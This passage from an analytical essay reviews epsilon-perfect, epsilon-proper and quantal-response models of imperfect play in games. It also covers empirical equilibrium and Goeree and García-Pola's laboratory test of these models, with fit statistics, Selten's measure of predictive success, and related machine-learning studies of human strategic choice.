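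For the converse, suppose that a player's options have different payoffs and that their probabilities are in the same order. We can then draw an increasing, positive function h through each pair of payoff and probability. If players choose each option with probability proportional to h of its payoff, the profile is a regular QRE. In g1, for example, R earns 88.1, Y earns 105.2 and B earns 124.5 against the observed frequencies, so h can be any increasing, positive function that equals 0.07, 0.22 and 0.71 at these payoffs.

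The construction fails when two options earn the same payoff but have different probabilities. Epsilon-proper profiles allow this, but regular QRE does not. In most games such ties are rare, so the two sets agree on almost all profiles. But if a game has two identical options, they tie at every profile, and the sets differ over a whole region.

M choice sets cover almost exactly the same profiles as these two models. All of these profiles are epsilon-perfect equilibria for some trembles, since a model that ranks every option correctly also makes the best one the most likely. But some epsilon-perfect equilibria are not among these profiles. In game g2, no regular QRE has B as the most common choice, but there is an S(ε) choice set in which players pick B most often and slip to R more often than to Y.

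### Using imperfect play to select Nash equilibria

In *Empirical equilibrium*, Velez and Brown (2018) use similar behaviour to choose among Nash equilibria, which was Selten's original purpose. They assume that a player picks one option more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of profiles with this property. Every proper equilibrium is empirical, so every finite game has at least one empirical equilibrium. They also prove that the empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular QRE as players' responses approach full maximisation.

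Unlike Selten's definition, Velez and Brown's does not rule out every weakly dominated strategy. They consider this an advantage because people often choose dominated options, both in laboratory auctions and in real decisions about schools and careers.

In the entry game, acquiescing earns the incumbent more whenever there is a chance of entry, so under this assumption the incumbent can never fight more than half the time. This rules out (stay out, fight). But fighting between a third and half of the time is still enough to keep a rational entrant out, so the Nash equilibria in which the incumbent plans to fight that often survive. Logit QRE reached one of them in the version of the game where uncontested entry earns 2.2.

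Empirical equilibrium can also be stricter than perfection, depending on the payoffs. In Myerson's 3×3 game, it keeps (M, C), an equilibrium that is perfect but not proper. This equilibrium requires players to slip to the third option at least half as often as to the first, even though the third is much worse.

If we change the two payoffs of −9 to −7.5, (M, C) requires slips to the third option to be at least twice as common as slips to the first. It is then still perfect but no longer empirical. Velez and Brown think it is reasonable for the prediction to depend on the size of this loss, although they don't expect behaviour to change exactly at the theoretical threshold. (M, C) is not proper, however large the loss.

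*Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019), which uses a newer name for the concept, notes that it is sensitive to how the options are listed. Suppose the incumbent has two identical ways to acquiesce. Fighting can then be no more likely than either of them, so the incumbent fights at most a third of the time, and the equilibria in which the entrant stays out disappear. With two identical ways to fight, the incumbent could fight up to two-thirds of the time, and more of those equilibria would survive. Listing the same response twice would probably not change how a real incumbent behaves.

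According to *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019), a Nash equilibrium that fails the test is implausible if the assumption about behaviour holds, but one that passes may still never occur. Velez and Brown found violations of this assumption in data from second-price auctions.

### Do sets predict too little?

M equilibrium predicts a region rather than a point, which makes it harder to refute. Goeree and Louis concede that it imposes only "weak restrictions on the data". Their five versions of matching pennies all have the same M choice set, a rectangle that covers a sixth of the possible frequencies. The average choices in every version fell inside it, but M equilibrium does not explain why behaviour differed between the versions or predict the direction of the differences.

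Goeree and García-Pola reply that the usual models also predict sets, without showing how large those sets are. QRE makes a point prediction only after a researcher has chosen a response function and estimated its parameters, often from the same data. The fair comparison is between the epsilon-perfect set and all the predictions the researcher could have reached with QRE.

They illustrate this with level-k reasoning. Two players each pick A or B and get nothing if they pick the same. Otherwise, the one who picked A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Level-1 players pick A, and level-2 players, who expect a level-1 opponent, pick B. If researchers can choose any mixture of levels, they can match any frequency of A from 0 to 100%. Requiring the levels to follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, narrows the range to between 1/2 and 5/8. The symmetric M equilibrium predicts a frequency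 between 1/2 and 2/3, which is nearly as precise as the restricted level-k model and far more precise than the unrestricted one.

By the same reasoning, data can refute regular QRE, even though unrestricted QRE can fit any data. Regular QRE allows infinitely many response functions, but their predictions all lie in M choice sets. In almost every game where some player has three options, those sets cover at most a sixth of all profiles. With three players who have three options each, no single set covers more than 1/216 of them.

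Goeree and García-Pola add that even a model chosen in advance would survive testing under a range of results. For logit QRE in g1, with 120 observations and a 5% significance test, these results form a band around the curve. This part of the reply is weaker because the band comes from sampling error and shrinks towards the curve as observations increase, whereas an S(ε) choice set stays the same size. A test of S equilibrium also has to allow for sampling error, which adds a similar band around the set.

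We can use the sets to predict some changes in behaviour. In the entry game at ε = 1/3, suppose uncontested entry earns 2.5 instead of 3. Entering is then best only if the incumbent fights less than a fifth of the time, so there is a second full-size choice set in which the entrant mostly stays out. Raising the payoff to 3 eliminates that set. Raising it from 3 to 30 changes nothing, because entering is already best throughout the only full-size choice set.

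When a theory allows several sets, it can also assign different groups of subjects to different sets after the fact, which makes it much harder to refute than the size of any single set suggests. Goeree and Louis ran two symmetric 3×3 games with the same best replies, a single Nash equilibrium and four M choice sets. In the first game, one set accounted for most of the behaviour, but in the second the average choice was outside all four. They suggested, plausibly, that subjects had failed to coordinate on one set, and they sorted the subjects' stated beliefs into seven clusters. In five of the clusters, the average choice was in or very near the set that matched those beliefs.

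M equilibrium did better in a game from Kohlberg and Mertens that has six pure Nash equilibria. The game has only one symmetric M choice set, which contained nearly all the observed choices.

Goeree and García-Pola's argument about hidden sets also applies to their own parameter, ε. A choice set for a small ε may cover only 1% of the triangle, but if researchers choose ε after seeing the data, they could have accepted any result in the union of the sets for all ε. With three options, that union can cover a third of the triangle. The small area is a fair measure of precision only if researchers fix ε in advance or estimate it from other games.

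## Testing the epsilon-perfect model in the laboratory

Goeree and García-Pola recruited 141 subjects for 16 sessions, six in a laboratory and ten online. They used thirteen games in which all players are in the same position and each chooses R, B or Y. Games G1 to G3 have three players, and g1 to g10 have two.

In every round, subjects saw the payoffs, picked an option and estimated the probability of each choice by another player. They then learned what the others had chosen and met new opponents. Games g4 to g6 lasted seven rounds, so each of the eight subjects met every other subject once. The other games lasted 15 rounds, with as few repeat meetings as possible. A random draw decided whether a round paid for the choice or for the stated belief, so subjects could not use one to insure against the other. They earned about 27 Australian dollars on average. The experiment produced 2,163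 choices, but only one or two groups played each game.

### Level-k reasoning

The models in the comparison were the epsilon-perfect and epsilon-proper models, logit QRE, S equilibrium and level-k. In level-k models, level-0 players choose at random and players at each higher level play the best reply to the level below. Goeree and Louis describe the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect to face a mixture of all the levels below their own.

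Goeree and García-Pola assumed that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so that the share of level-k players is

e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. In g1, a level-1 player picks B, which earns 116.7 on average against random play, compared with 80 for Y and 46.7 for R. The best reply to B is R, so a level-2 player picks R. All three options earn the same against R, so higher levels are indifferent.

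At the best-fitting value, τ = 0.51, 60% of players are level-0, 31% are level-1 and 8% are level-2. If the few remaining players split evenly among R, B and Y, the model predicts 28% R, 51% B and 21% Y, compared with the observed 7%, 71% and 22%. A higher τ would add the level-1 players needed to explain the share of B, but it would also add level-2 players, who choose R.

### The goodness-of-fit test

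For each model and game, Goeree and García-Pola found the parameter value that made the observed choices most likely. Let L be the likelihood of the choices at that value, and let L_max be their likelihood under the observed frequencies themselves, which is the highest any model could reach. The test statistic is

G = 2 ln(L_max / L)

They divided G by the threshold that it should exceed only 1% of the time if the model is correct. The test therefore rejects the model when the normalised G is above 1. The threshold is 9.21 for a game with one session and 13.28 for a game with two, because the test scores each session's frequencies separately.

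In g1, the reported figures correspond to 9 choices of R, 85 of B and 26 of Y. The epsilon-perfect estimate is ε = 0.206, which predicts about 15% R, 71% B and 15% Y, or 17.5, 85 and 17.5 choices. This gives

G = 2 · [9 ln(9/17.5) + 26 ln(26/17.5)] ≈ 8.6

The normalised value is 0.94, so the model narrowly passes. It gets the share of B right but doesn't predict that subjects chose Y almost three times as often as R. Given how subjects played, Y earned about 19 points less than B, and R about 36 less. The epsilon-proper model, in which mistakes that lose more points are rarer, predicts 7% R, 70% B and 22% Y at ε = 0.318.

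The table gives the observed percentages of R, B and Y, the epsilon-perfect estimate of ε, and each model's normalised G.

| Game | R, B, Y (%) | ε | Epsilon-perfect | Epsilon-proper | Logit QRE | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 90, 6, 4 | 0.053 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| G2 | 20, 50, 30 | 0.110 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 3.96 | 6.41 |
| G3 | 7, 66, 27 | 0.254 | 2.97 | 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
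| g1 | 7, 71, 22 | 0.206 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.71 |
| g2 | 6, 88, 6 | 0.066 | 1.23 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| g3 | 14, 38, 48 | 0.370 | 1.24 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| g4 | 5, 91, 4 | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| g5 | 77, 20, 4 | 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.07 | 0.94 |
| g6 | 2, 7, 91 | 0.049 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| g7 | 65, 29, 6 | 0.062 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| g8 | 18, 7, 76 | 0.159 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 4.60 | 0.87 |
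| g9 | 58, 15, 27 | 0.123 | 1.68 | 4.70 | 6.97 | 8.94 |
| g10 | 8, 89, 3 | 0.063 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 26.0 |

The test rejects the epsilon-perfect model in 5 games, epsilon-proper in 4, level-k in 7 and logit QRE in 9. It never rejects S equilibrium, whose highest value, 0.35, occurs in g3.

### Where the epsilon-perfect model succeeds and fails

The epsilon-perfect model is never very far from the data. Its worst value is 2.97, while each of the other three models in the table has a value above 20 in at least one game. Its average over the thirteen games is 0.90, compared with 3.08 for epsilon-proper.

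That advantage over epsilon-proper comes entirely from g2 and g3. As shown earlier, the epsilon-proper model cannot make B the most likely choice in g2 and allows only random play in g3. Without these two games, the two models' averages are almost identical, at 0.84 and 0.85.

The model fails worst in G3, for the same reason that it nearly fails in g1. Subjects chose Y about four times as often as R, and no single ε can produce two such different error rates when B is the best option. G3 had 270 choices and g1 only 120. With twice as many choices at the same frequencies, the test would have rejected the model in g1 too.

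In g2, by contrast, ε = 0.066 reproduces the overall frequencies almost exactly. The rejection comes from differences between the two sessions, which one value of ε could not capture.

In g7, R and B are identical options, but subjects chose R 65% of the time and B 29%. Regular QRE cannot produce such a split. The epsilon-perfect model fits it easily, though it does not explain why subjects preferred R.

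The difference between 5 rejections and 4 means little, because the exact number depends on how one runs the test. Statisticians normally lower the threshold when they estimate a parameter from the same data. With one estimated parameter, the threshold for g1 would be 6.63 instead of 9.21, and the test would reject the epsilon-perfect model. But the test rejects too easily, because it treats all 120 choices as independent, although they came from eight people who made 15 choices each and saw one another's choices.

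The failures are real, but the games are not a random sample, so nine rejections out of thirteen do not show how often logit QRE would fail in general. Goeree and García-Pola included g7 and g8 to test QRE's prediction that people choose identical or nearly identical options about equally often. They included g9 and g10 because level-k predicts that everybody above level 0 picks R in both. Subjects chose R 58% of the time in g9 and 8% in g10.

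### Proper and improper equilibria

The conflicting evidence on properness mentioned earlier comes from games g4 and g5. Most subjects chose B, the proper equilibrium, in g4, but in g5 most chose R, which is perfect but not proper.

The epsilon-perfect model did better in g4 and the epsilon-proper model did better in g5, the reverse of what one might expect, although both models pass in both games. In g4, subjects made the two possible mistakes about equally often, as the epsilon-perfect model assumes. In g5, the epsilon-proper model with ε = 0.235 predicts about 77% R, 18% B and 4% Y, close to what subjects did. Properness rules out R only in the limit as ε goes to zero, and at 0.235 the model's predictions are far from that limit.

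Goeree and García-Pola explain both results by the beliefs that support each option. In g4 and g5, as in most of the games, the most common choice was a best reply to the average stated belief, whether or not it was a perfect or proper equilibrium.

### Does epsilon carry over to other games?

The estimates of ε range from 0.027 in g5 to 0.370 in g3. When a single option is best, a player picks it 95% of the time at the lower value and 57% at the higher one. An estimate from one game can therefore predict play in another poorly.

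Part of this variation is unrelated to how careful people are. At ε = 0.027, the probability of choosing an inferior option is only 2.6%, yet subjects in g5 chose B 20% of the time. The model can fit this only if B is tied with R and most choices of B are deliberate. If B counted as a mistake, the estimate of ε would be much higher.

Goeree and García-Pola interpret the rest as a difference in complexity, meaning how hard it is to find the best reply. Game g3 is complex in this sense because two options tie for best against each choice the opponent can make. But the model has no rule for calculating ε from the payoffs.

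To test whether the models could predict new games, they estimated each parameter on some of the games and used it to predict the others, repeating this for different selections of games. In 16,368 comparisons, the epsilon-perfect model predicted better than epsilon-proper 74.2% of the time, better than logit QRE 97.1% of the time and better than level-k 98.2% of the time. These comparisons reuse the same few games in overlapping combinations, so they provide far less evidence than their number suggests. (The number itself is puzzling: there are 16,368 ways to choose between 2 and 13 games out of 14, but the experiment had thirteen.)

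S equilibrium predicted better than the epsilon-perfect model in 99.7% of comparisons. It has an advantage here because it predicts a set, which fits perfectly if the observed frequencies fall anywhere inside it. In g1, the S estimate of ε is 0.31, the ratio of Y choices to B choices (26/85). This is the smallest value at which the set includes the observed frequencies.

Raising ε enlarges the sets, so it can only improve the fit. A single ε estimated from several games by maximum likelihood should therefore rise to the value needed to fit the hardest game, which is 0.80 for G2 and 1.00 for g3. Sets that large can cover more than a quarter of the triangle of possible frequencies. The result shows that the sets usually contain what people do, but it does not account for precision.

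### Selten's measure of predictive success

Selten had proposed a way to penalise theories for predicting too much. The measure, which he introduced with Krischker in 1983, is

m = r − a

The hit rate r is the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly, and the area a is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows every outcome has r = a = 1 and scores zero. A theory that predicts a single outcome and is always wrong also scores about zero.

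Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, compared this formula, r − a, with two alternatives, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a), and derived it from axioms. Goeree and García-Pola used it to compare S equilibrium with regular QRE and level-k, allowing every regular response function for QRE and every mixture of levels for level-k. The first three columns below show their pooled results. The last two show the alternative measures, calculated from the same rounded figures.

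| | Hit rate r | Area a | r − a | r/a | (r − a)/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium, ε = 0.167 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.52 | about 12 | 0.55 |
| Regular QRE | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| Level-k | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.34 |

S equilibrium ranks first under all three formulas. It is about as accurate as regular QRE but allows a quarter as many outcomes. The order of the other two depends on the formula.

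Goeree and García-Pola summarise the result as 58% of the data in 5% of the space. The hit rates are fractions of the number of subjects, such as 7 out of 8 in g4, so each data point is evidently one subject's choice frequencies over a whole game. At ε = 0.167, a subject who played 15 rounds could choose each inferior option at most twice and still count as a hit. So in 58% of cases, a subject chose the predicted option nearly every time.

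This precision and the success in the goodness-of-fit test come from different values of ε. With ε fixed at 0.167, the average choices would fall inside the S equilibrium sets in only about five of the thirteen games, judging by the separate estimates for each game. The experiment therefore does not show that S equilibrium can be precise and cover nearly all the group averages with the same ε.

### What players expected

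The stated beliefs allow a more direct test of the models. Level-k implies that players expect either random play or a single option with certainty. Only 3.7% of stated beliefs fit this description. QRE implies that beliefs match actual choices, but the average belief differed significantly from the average choice in all thirteen games.

S equilibrium requires beliefs to imply the same best option as actual choices do. Pooled over all games, 78% of stated beliefs met this requirement. About 64% of choices were best replies to the subject's own stated belief, 26% were second-best and 11% were the worst option.

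The 78% is more impressive if the condition is hard to meet. In g1, B is the best reply to 92% of all possible beliefs, so the subjects' 98% is only slightly better than random beliefs would achieve. In g3, only 59% of subjects' beliefs implied the right option, the lowest figure of all, but a random belief would do so a third of the time. If one subtracts the area (the share of possible beliefs that meet the condition) from the success rate, as Selten did for choices, g3 supports the theory more strongly than g1.

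The 100% reported for g2 is even less informative. In that game, R is never the best reply to a belief that gives every option some chance, and B and Y do equally well against the observed choices, so any such belief counts as correct. The pooled 78% is lower than the thirteen separate percentages imply, apparently because only B counts as correct in g2 there.

The stated beliefs may also be inaccurate. Goeree and García-Pola rewarded them using a version of the binarized scoring rule, under which a more accurate report gives a better chance of winning a prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule by telling people the true probability of an event and asking them to report it. People who saw how their report affected their chance of winning often gave a less extreme number than the true one, and feedback after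 each round had a similar effect. Such errors barely reduce the chance of winning. For example, reporting 70% when the true probability is 80% lowers it from 84% to 83%. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre.

In all thirteen games, subjects on average gave the most common choice a lower probability than its actual frequency. In g4, they put it at 56% when it was 91%. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the payment rule alone, but smaller gaps, such as 60% against 65% in g7, might. The evidence that beliefs are wrong in every game is therefore weaker than the significance tests suggest. The bias can also favour S equilibrium. In g1, B is the best reply to random play, so a report pulled towards the centre is more likely to count as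 correct.

### Evidence from other research

Goeree and García-Pola tested their own theory, and no one appears to have independently replicated the study. It is still listed as a working paper from July 2023. In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, Gui and Taşkesen (2025) cite it for the point that M equilibrium can allow too much, but they propose a different model, based on random payoff errors, and illustrate it with simulations.

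*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested related ideas on a larger scale, using 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. The 4,900 participants got no feedback between games, so the data show how people play a game for the first time. The researchers scored each model on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model that combined level-1 reasoning, payoff-sensitive errors and risk aversion scored 82%.

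This suggests that level-k did poorly in the thirteen games partly because Goeree and García-Pola tested a bare version, in which players above level 0 never make mistakes. *ElementaryNet* (2025) also supports the idea of levels. It describes a neural network that cannot reason about other players and predicts human choices poorly by itself. When the researchers added higher-level players who respond to the network's predictions, the combined model did as well as the best existing model.

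Zhu and colleagues also found that the amount of error varies from game to game. The score rose to 96% when they fixed players at level 2 but let a neural network set both the amount of error in each game and the amount players expected from others. People were more likely to choose an option the larger its expected advantage, but this relationship was weaker in games the network identified as noisy. In the epsilon-perfect model with a single ε, the probability of error doesn't depend on the size of the advantage or vary between games.

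Zhu and colleagues then built an index of a game's complexity from its payoffs alone, using features such as the number of reasoning steps needed to reach equilibrium and how hard it is to weigh the options against each other. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games with a higher index, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). A researcher with a similar index for games with three options could set ε before anyone plays, and new data could then refute the predicted variation in ε.
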